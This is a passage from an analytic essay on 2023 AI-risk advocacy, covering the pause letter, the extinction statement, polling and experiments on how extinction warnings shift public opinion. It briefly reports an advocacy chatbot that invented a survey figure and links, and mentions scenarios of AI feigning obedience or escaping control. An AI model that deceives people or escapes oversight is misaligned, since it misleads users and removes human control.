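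Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, made a different criticism in the comments on peterhartree's *Katja Grace* (2022), a repost of the essay. He thought Grace had grouped too many different things under "slowing down." He would use the term for reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which agreeing on good safety practices or raising the alarm need not do. This is fair, and it weakens her claim that slowing down is commonplace. Her conclusion was more cautious than her examples, though. She said she was undecided about whether any particular attempt was a good idea, and asked only that people stop dismissing all of them.

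### The pause letter

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, made one of the "huge asks". It called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to stop. Meanwhile, laboratories and independent experts would develop shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. Work on less powerful systems could continue.

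The request set its limit at systems "more powerful than GPT-4" without giving a way to measure that, and OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it. It would have been hard for a rival to know whether it had crossed the line, or for an inspector to prove it.

The Future of Life Institute eventually listed 31,810 signatures on the letter. Its newsletter first named Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. News coverage often put Elon Musk first, as the South African news site Daily Maverick did when it republished the letter as *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023). Musk's name drew attention, but critics could easily point out that he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's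 chief executive.

The letter covered propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control of civilisation, so people with different worries could sign it, but several groups also found something to object to. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, whose research on the dangers of language models the institute had cited, replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical future minds and neglected what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted regulation that made companies disclose their training data and answer for their products. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued that each of the letter's fears had a more realistic version. For example, they were more concerned about companies using artists' work without payment than about machines replacing everyone's jobs. Researchers later ran experiments to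 test whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

Sceptics of the risk objected to the pause. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, called it a terrible idea. He said that only governments could enforce it, and that it would set a bad precedent for them to pause a technology they didn't understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI extinction risk, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little. He argued in *Time* magazine that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite worldwide halt. When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about this prediction the next day, it drew laughter.

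No major laboratory announced a pause. In May, Google said it was training a new model called Gemini, and in December it advertised the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most tests. OpenAI's Altman criticised the letter in April for lacking technical detail, but he also said that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI may for a while have done roughly what the signatories asked, though not because of the letter, since companies often spend months improving and selling one large model before they train the next.

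The Future of Life Institute had ended the letter by pointing out that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, which was also Grace's argument. But the scientists who paused recombinant DNA research were stopping their own experiments, whereas the letter's signatories were mostly asking other people to stop.

### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety had been preparing for such a moment. In the 2023 discussion of why advocates were unprepared, its director, Dan Hendrycks, commented that he had moved much of his time from technical research to outreach in 2022, after meeting well-connected people who were growing anxious about AI even before ChatGPT. He ran a competition for short arguments about AI risk and began a textbook. He also wrote a paper on how competition could favour selfish AI systems, which he held back until GPT-4's release. He said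 the paper's scenario polled much better than one in which an AI pretends to be obedient and then turns on people, but he gave no figures.

On 30 May 2023 the center published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no demand for a pause, a law or any other specific measure. Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

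A short text widens a list of signatories for a simple reason, which is that people must accept everything they sign. Imagine a letter with five claims, each of which four in five potential signatories accept. If their doubts are unrelated, the share who can sign the whole letter is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

With one claim it would be 80%. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could all sign the statement without promising to change anything at their companies. Bill Gates, who had rejected the idea of a pause, signed it too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had avoided criticising Google in public until he left it that month. Hundreds of academics also signed, including several from China. After this it was much harder to claim that only outsiders and cranks worried about extinction.

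The center gave up any way of telling whether signatories had acted on the statement. One person could read "global priority" as a call for a worldwide ban, another as a call for more research grants, and a company could keep building larger models without contradicting the statement. Signatories who disagreed about almost every policy therefore looked more united than they were. Researchers concerned with present harms repeated their earlier complaint, and some readers disliked that the examples left out climate change. Adding it might have pleased them but put off people on the right, so writing even a single sentence involved some political choices.

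Grace had guessed, admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders that the danger was a massive deal would bring about "a decent slow-down". Five months later, several of those leaders publicly agreed in the statement that extinction was a danger worth prioritising, but their companies didn't slow down. The leaders may have privately doubted the danger or feared losing ground to competitors.

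### What Americans thought of the two appeals

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed Americans about both appeals within weeks of their release. In April 2023 it polled about 2,400 adults on pausing some AI research, and estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with most of the rest neutral. YouGov's polls had found support of around 60%, and Rethink Priorities thought its own more neutral wording might explain the difference. In the same survey, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Many supporters of a pause must therefore have worried little about AI, and their support may not have been very firm.

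In June Rethink Priorities showed the one-sentence statement to a similar number of people, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. The eight-point gap in support doesn't establish that the statement was the better message, because agreeing that something is a priority is a smaller commitment than backing a halt to research. Some respondents may also have agreed because people tend to agree with statements in surveys.

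Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample for their reasons. This time 31% disagreed with the statement, and researchers sorted their written answers into themes. One answer could fall under more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
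| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The last row represents two people, which implies that about 310 to 360 people disagreed. That is enough to trust the order of the largest themes, but not to rank the small ones.

Few respondents said that extinction is science fiction, the objection advocates most often prepare for. The most common answer was that other problems should take priority, and the statement's wording encouraged this by ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A respondent could reject that ranking and still support strong safety rules. Younger people gave this answer more often than older ones (43% to 28%), frequently with climate change in mind, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison and wanted a larger study to confirm it. The "not yet" answers suggest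 that the two sides also misunderstand each other about timing. These respondents saw the lack of an immediate threat as reason enough not to act yet, whereas advocates think it makes this a good time to act.

Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Someone who dislikes the statement on instinct may later cite nuclear war as the reason, and would not change sides if an advocate answered that objection.

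### What governments did next

On 29 March 2023, as newspapers were reporting the pause letter, the British government published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI and no new law for the time being. By 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a global summit on AI safety. The two appeals are obvious candidates for what changed in those ten weeks.

But the order of events allows other explanations. In April the government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the official account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. The Center for AI Safety published its statement six days later. During the same period, Hinton left Google to warn about AI, the companies were lobbying governments directly, and millions of people were trying ChatGPT.

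Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before the one-sentence statement, so the statement can't have prompted the hearing. The pause letter did come up. Senators asked about a moratorium, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had signed the letter. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. In July the same subcommittee heard from Bengio and Stuart Russell. Both had signed the pause letter, but they were prominent enough that senators might have invited them anyway.

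President Biden's executive order of 30 October required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Transformer counts the order among the successes of the inside game, along with the UK's AI Security Institute, and notes that the Trump administration later rescinded it. If that is right, some of the clearest policy gains of 2023 owed more to officials and advisers than to public appeals. The two are hard to separate, though, because widely reported warnings from famous scientists make an adviser's job easier.

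That September, Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told the *Guardian* that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, but that it had made more difference than he expected. He was not a neutral judge, and there is firmer evidence that politicians used the Center for AI Safety's sentence. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address the same month, and Sunak quoted it in a speech the week before his summit. Sunak then said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk at that point, and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

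At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to study the risks together and meet again. The declaration did not include a pause or any binding limit on what a company may train.

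## Experiments on whether extinction warnings change minds

By the time governments met at Bletchley Park, critics of the extinction warnings had settled on the complaint that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and that a week later the *Washington Post* ran a dismissive article about elite universities that had become fixated on it. Critics and advocates agreed that the warnings had an effect. Researchers have since tried to measure it, in studies ranging from three large experiments to a pilot that included the researcher's friends and family.

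### The distraction hypothesis

The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists tested what they call the distraction hypothesis, the critics' claim that hearing about existential threats makes people less concerned about present problems such as biased software, misinformation and job losses. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All the participants were American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to search for flattering results afterwards.

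They assigned participants at random to four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group's headlines were about immediate dangers, a third group's were about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in how excitable the writing was. Participants then rated AI's capability of causing various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened. (Only the third experiment included all three ratings.)

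The existential headlines changed the ratings as follows, compared with the control group:

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
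| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually count anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Even if none of the effects existed, about three or four of those tests would come out significant by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

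A handful of headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, a small change that appeared in two separate samples. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The only result that supports the critics is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Its estimate was +0.11, and its published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that result.

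The wording of the capability question also weakens the evidence for a rise in existential concern. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that respondents could confuse how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Someone might also choose a higher number because the headlines made AI sound powerful, without expecting a catastrophe any more than before.

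Participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presented this as the main finding. But participants rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact. That is strange if they took "existential" literally, since very few people can think that biased software would be as bad as the end of humanity. A scale that stops at 10 may leave too little room to separate the two. Some people may also find extinction too unreal to rate.

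Reading five headlines in a survey is not much like following months of news coverage. Participants read them because they were paid to, answered the questions in the same sitting, and didn't have to give up one issue for another. A newspaper editor with room for one AI story has to make that choice, as does a foundation with one grant to make or a parliamentary committee with one free afternoon. If extinction warnings crowd out present harms in those decisions, an experiment on individual opinion would not detect it.

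That version of the complaint is still in dispute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the distraction claim largely unsupported in politics too, because attention to immediate AI problems had held steady or grown while talk of existential risk spread. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because attention to everything about AI grew after ChatGPT, and nobody knows how much more attention present harms would have received without the extinction debate. Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton computer scientists who had criticised the pause letter, has said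 he was wrong about distraction. He pointed out that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's policy work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

### Frightening and hopeful versions of the warning

Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of three articles or to a control group, and described the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. The fear version covered only the dangers, the hope version focused on promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

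The fear article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of its readers chose 7, "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. But readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which offset some of its effect.

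The differences were smaller on policy. Readers of all three articles were more willing than the control group to have a federal agency regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The average was highest for the hope article, but the three articles didn't differ significantly. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause. The fear and hope articles both slightly increased people's stated intention to read more about the risks or talk to someone about them.

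Johanna's explanation is that frightened readers supported a pause more and hopeful readers supported it less. The evidence for this is weaker than the comparison between articles, because random assignment determined which article people read, not how they felt about it. Someone already worried about AI is more likely to report fear after reading and to want a pause. There was also only one article of each type, so, as a commenter pointed out, something else about the three texts might have caused the differences. Johanna also advised caution about the results, having tested "too many things without robust hypotheses".

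Advocates often assume that people would take the danger more seriously if they thought it was close. The closest test of this assumption concerns job loss. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang had 2,440 American adults read about experts who predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions. They told three random groups that this would happen in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. Support for retraining, a universal basic income and other government responses hardly differed between the groups. The university's article is inconsistent about worry. It first attributes a slight rise to the shorter timelines, but later reports that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggested that a distant date may have seemed more credible. If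 so, warning that disaster is two years away makes it seem more urgent but less believable, which could leave people no more worried overall.

### The AI Impacts polls

AI Impacts, the group that Katja Grace led, has also tested arguments for AI risk on the public, in what it called a "casual little survey". *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

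In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates were high to begin with. The median was 11%, and some very high answers pulled the average up to 24%.

The gap between the 20% who moved up and the 15% who moved down is close to what chance could produce. Out of 500 people, those shares are about 100 and 75. If the arguments had no effect and each of those 175 people was equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would still turn up about 7% of the time. AI Impacts didn't claim more than this, and described the poll as small, scrappy and without careful analysis or error checking.

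In the first round, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it also said they found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts eventually attributed the drop to the counterarguments it had listed under each argument. When it removed them, estimates rose overall. But it compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, so the rounds could have differed in other ways. If that explanation is right, it is bad news for campaigners, because their opponents will certainly supply the counterarguments. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, to test whether people found the counterarguments more convincing or were just reacting to the existence of an objection.

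The way people entered their answers made a big difference too. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and others clicked a button for a range, such as 5–25%. People with sliders moved more in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice if you've forgotten the number. People with buttons gave much lower estimates from the start. The buttons included "<1%" and "1–5%", and AI Impacts thinks that this made a low answer seem more acceptable. A button also hides some changes, since a person who goes from 6% to 24% clicks the same one both times. To calculate averages, AI Impacts treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, which for 5–25% is

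$$\sqrt{5 \times 25} \approx 11.2$$

That may partly explain why the median was 11%. If the choice between a slider and a button changes answers more than an argument does, people probably don't have a settled number in mind for an argument to change.

AI Impacts included a control among the real arguments it tested. It had the same introduction, which promised an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The control ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates of the risk, roughly as expected, although two genuine arguments did worse. Yet people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, so a campaigner who chose messages by asking people what they found compelling could have picked it over arguments that raised estimates more. Individual answers were also hard to interpret. One participant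 rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, even though advocates use it constantly and the one-sentence statement of 2023 relied on little else. One reader suggested that this was because the text reported that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. A typical participant had already said 11%, so trusting the experts would mean lowering that estimate. This could be anchoring, the pull towards a number one has just seen, or a sensible adjustment to expert opinion. If the explanation is right, people who start below 5% should raise their estimates and people who start above it should lower them. Advocates could then avoid the problem by quoting the same experts without the 5%.

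No argument's ranking is secure, because dividing 500 people among eleven arguments leaves about 45 for each. At the overall rates, nine of those 45 would raise their risk estimates and seven would lower them, so two or three people answering differently could move an argument several places. AI Impacts found that arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates more than arguments about hostile new agents. This finding is interesting but too tentative to justify redesigning a campaign.

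### Studies without a control group

Some studies that measured people's views before and after a warning, without a control group, found much larger effects. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first of these, a study by Alexia Georgiadis of 500 Americans and Dutch people. She divided them into ten surveys of 50, each using a different news article or video. These included a clip of Elon Musk, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and articles from Vox, the *Washington Post* and Dutch newspapers. On average, participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% beforehand and 20.3% afterwards.

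That rise of 6.8 points is about five times the rise in the AI Impacts polls. Part of the difference could be real, since a CNN report with dramatic footage may well be more persuasive than a short written argument. But without a control group, the study can't show how much of the rise the media caused, particularly as participants could easily guess why they were asked the same question about AI and extinction again right after a warning.

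Georgiadis's other measure was more generous still. She asked participants to name three things that could cause human extinction, and counted them as more aware if AI moved up their list or appeared on it for the first time. By this standard an average of 40% became more aware, and the figure for the most successful item was 64%. Anyone who moved AI down the list counted as "no effect", however, which means that this measure could only show success or nothing. Scored in the same way, the AI Impacts poll would have "raised awareness" in 20% of people, and the 15% who moved in the opposite direction would have vanished. A commenter on Otto's post raised the same objection. (The average of the percentage estimates doesn't have this problem, because falls bring it down.)

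Videos outperformed articles by an average of 4.8 points, and advocates have since put a lot of effort into video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI had sponsored an episode of the YouTube science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. But Georgiadis compared only a few videos with a few articles, and some were better made than others. The comments on Otto's post show how hard it is to explain even one success. One reader attributed the CNN item's strong result to Hawking's reputation. Another replied that most of the item was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mainly about Hawking had not performed unusually well. The sample was also probably more liberal than the public. Peter Wildeford, another commenter, warned that 74% of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

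In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group behind Georgiadis's study, repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven items. Every item raised the average estimate, by between about 4 and 11 points. The group concluded that reputable sources have more influence, because outlets with more trusted names, such as *The Economist* and CNN, tended to do better than Fox News. But some of its own figures count against this, since two articles from *Time* magazine had very different effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt produced the largest increase, 11 points, while another article on the same danger produced one of the smallest, about 4. The Fox News video matched *The Economist* at about 8 points.

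To test who should deliver a warning, researchers would have to give everyone the same text and change only the name attached to it. The studies of news items can't isolate the messenger's effect, because each outlet had its own story. Limited evidence suggests that the answer depends on the audience. The research firm Engagious (2026) found that warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

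The follow-up study also shows how quickly awareness of AI risk can change. In December 2022, 6.9% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction before they had been shown anything. By April 2023, 12.3% did. The observatory reported this as 178% growth, but the increase is 78%, and the two figures aren't fully comparable because only the earlier sample included Dutch people. The observatory thought that coverage of ChatGPT, which had dominated technology news for months, might explain the rise.

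The audience can also be a problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 people who had chosen to go to a talk on the subject, and so were unusually interested in it.

### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Noah Wilson ran a pilot study while taking a course on AI safety. He gave 100 Americans one of four short texts, which took about three minutes to read, and then asked how the text had affected them. He didn't measure their opinions beforehand. Of the participants, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk is very easy to influence.

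Wilson's study relied on participants' own reports of whether a warning had made them more concerned. It has no answers from before they read the text, and no control group that read about something else. People asked this question right after reading a warning are likely to say yes out of politeness, or because they mistake having thought about a worry for having acquired one. In the AI Impacts polls, people called the music argument compelling even though it contained no warning. Twenty of Wilson's participants were also friends and family who had been listening to him talk about AI for months. The other 80 came from Prolific and cost him $125.71, which gives an idea of the resources available for this research.

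Wilson did assign the Prolific participants' texts so that he could compare them. One reported experts' views, another explained how an AI system might take its goals too literally, a third used an analogy for superintelligence and the last was a story about gradually losing control. The story had the highest scores, but the differences weren't statistically significant. He also reported an effect size, Cohen's *f*, of 0.228 for concern, and described it as a moderate impact of the reading. It is something else. In a comparison of this kind, *f* follows from the test statistic *F*, the number of groups *k* and the number of people *N*:

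$$f = \sqrt{\frac{F(k-1)}{N-k}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.67 \times 3}{96}} \approx 0.228$$

The statistic *f* measures how much the four texts differ from one another, compared with how much people differ within each group. If all four had terrified everyone equally, *f* would have been zero. So the 0.228 is the same non-significant difference between the texts on another scale, and it doesn't measure whether reading any of them changed people's minds.

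The thinnest evidence of this kind concerns a chatbot that argues that AI could kill everyone. MikhailSamin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, reported 24 ratings with a median of 5, on a scale that ran up to "Completely changed my mind". The ratings come only from users who chose to answer, and one person who gave a zero already agreed. A commenter complained that the chatbot had invented a survey figure and supported it with dead links. MikhailSamin acknowledged that it made up links and sometimes numbers, but said that this was rare and that most conversations were about the arguments. Users persuaded by an invented statistic may change their minds again if they look it up.

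### How long the effects last, and whether people act

Hardly any of this research followed people beyond the day they read the warning. Otto acknowledged that Georgiadis hadn't measured how long the effects she found lasted, and added that in earlier research "about half of the measured effects" tended to persist. It isn't clear whether he meant that half of the effects survived or that they shrank by half, and the earlier research wasn't about AI extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory also listed short-term measurement among its study's limits. The closest thing to a follow-up is Battiston and colleagues' experiment on AI and jobs, where the effects on policy preferences had disappeared after about two months.

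Cost is one reason for the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, or of the changes in their answers if the researcher measures everyone twice. If the changes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a warning raises estimates by 1.3, as in the AI Impacts polls, a study would need about 950 people in each group. If half of the effect has gone a month later, detecting the rest would take four times as many people, or about 3,800 in each group, and the researcher would have to start with more because some people won't come back.

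A search found no randomised trial from 2026 that gave people an extinction warning and then measured their opinions weeks later or recorded what they did about it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on persuasion in general. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, chatbots tried to change participants' views or persuade them to act, for example by signing a petition or giving money to charity. The chatbots had sizable effects on behaviour, but the researchers found no evidence that success in changing attitudes went along with success in changing behaviour, which gives advocates a reason to doubt their own measurements. Giving people information helped change their attitudes, but the researchers found no sign that it helped change their actions.

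That doesn't prove that the two are unrelated, and a conversation with a chatbot differs in many ways from reading an article. But almost every study of extinction warnings has measured attitudes, usually as a rating or a percentage. If Hackenburg and colleagues' result carries over, the warning that most raises someone's estimate of the risk of extinction may not be the one that gets them to write to their representative. Stated intentions, like the ones Johanna recorded, can only partly substitute for measures of action, since few of the people who told Battiston and colleagues that they would sign a petition did.

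## Message tests that compare extinction with jobs and children

Most of those experiments compared an extinction warning with no warning, or with another version of the same warning. Campaigners also have to decide whether to open with extinction or with another subject, such as jobs or children's safety. Trippenbach and colleagues compared six subjects in October 2025, and extinction came last.

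### How the Seismic Foundation's test worked

The team wrote 18 short messages about AI, all similar in length, with three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Over two days, 1,063 Americans from five online panels judged the messages in a MaxDiff test. The team set quotas to balance the sample and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

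Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and each message appeared roughly 3,540 times across the whole sample.

The simplest way to turn those choices into a score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen most compelling} - \text{times chosen least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

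Suppose people pick a message as most compelling in 30% of its showings and as least compelling in 20%. Its score is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10. If everyone chose at random, both shares would be 25% and every message would score about zero. Researchers often fit a more elaborate statistical model, but Trippenbach and colleagues also interpret a score of zero to mean that people picked the message as best and worst about equally often. With 3,540 showings, chance would move a score by only about 0.02 either way, or somewhat more after weighting.

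Every question produces one "most" choice and one "least" choice, so the scores of all 18 messages must average about zero. One of the six themes therefore has to rank last, even if people find all of them alarming.

### Which themes did best

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children, which had the most consistent scores because all three did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

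The sentence "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" accounted for much of the mental health theme's poor score. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero. Trippenbach and colleagues think a message's theme mattered more than its wording, because messages about jobs and children did well however they were phrased. That is a fair conclusion for those two themes, but the therapist sentence shows how much one bad line can lower a three-sentence average. Three sentences are also too few to judge everything a campaigner might say about extinction.

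The ranking varied between groups. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. Women favoured the messages about children more than men did, and even people without children ranked that theme second. Messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, while those about mental health got more attention from people aged 35 to 44. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

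The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it is the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among 18 to 24-year-olds. That age group probably had only about 120 people, so its exact ranking of the themes is uncertain. Transformer's article *The AI safety movement needs normies* repeats the abstract's stronger claim, saying that existential risk is last "across every demographic".

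### Whether a compelling message makes people act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only which of four sentences people picked on a screen. Nobody had to sign or write anything, and the team did not measure opinions before and after, so the test does not show whether the messages changed anyone's opinion or led anyone to act. People are also poor at predicting what they will do, as the petitions in Battiston and colleagues' experiment showed.

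Participants in the team's own focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. So although jobs was the winning theme, it may lead people to retrain rather than act politically. Children's safety looks more promising because a parent can't solve that problem by retraining. Participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots.

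A message may also do well because people already agree with it. In the Seismic Foundation's earlier five-country survey, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. It is easy to call a sentence compelling when it repeats a familiar worry, while an unfamiliar worry has to be explained in a line or two. Repeating a familiar worry is fine if a campaign wants to mobilise people who are already on its side, but they have probably heard the argument before, and hearing it again may add nothing. A campaign could test this by sending different emails to random parts of its mailing list and counting how many letters from each group reach representatives.

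All this research comes from people who work in advocacy or policy. The Seismic Foundation's partners were Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe that existential risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to lose. But they had already used psychology and polling to argue for focusing on everyday harms, and they present the test as validating that argument.

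### The audiences Seismic recommends

Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest whom to approach first. In the five-country survey, about 10,000 people placed themselves on 15 scales, each running between two opposed statements. The team combined overlapping answers into fewer dimensions, then used an algorithm to sort people with similar views into 20 segments. They picked five segments whose members worried about AI or their own jobs and were in the habit of taking civic action, and focused on two of these.

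"Tech-Positive Urbanites", the equivalent of 20.2 million people in the five countries, are well educated, use AI a lot and go to protests more than average. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", the equivalent of 31.2 million, are richer, somewhat older and socially progressive, and they vote and sign petitions. Sixty percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any segment.

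The paper describes these segments as the easiest to mobilise, but that is partly a result of selection, since the team chose them for being worried and active. It also reports no message scores for them. I'm not convinced that jobs would be the best subject for World Guardians, who feel their own jobs are fairly safe. They worry about future generations and about AI making decisions in war, so a warning about humanity's future might appeal to them more than to the average American.

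### Other tests from 2026

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in six states (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). The messages it tested were five quotations from public figures, shown in random order without the speakers' names.

| Speaker | Gist of the quotation | Voters who agreed |
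|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress will make life vastly better | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The US should cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation, not a risk to fear | 32% |

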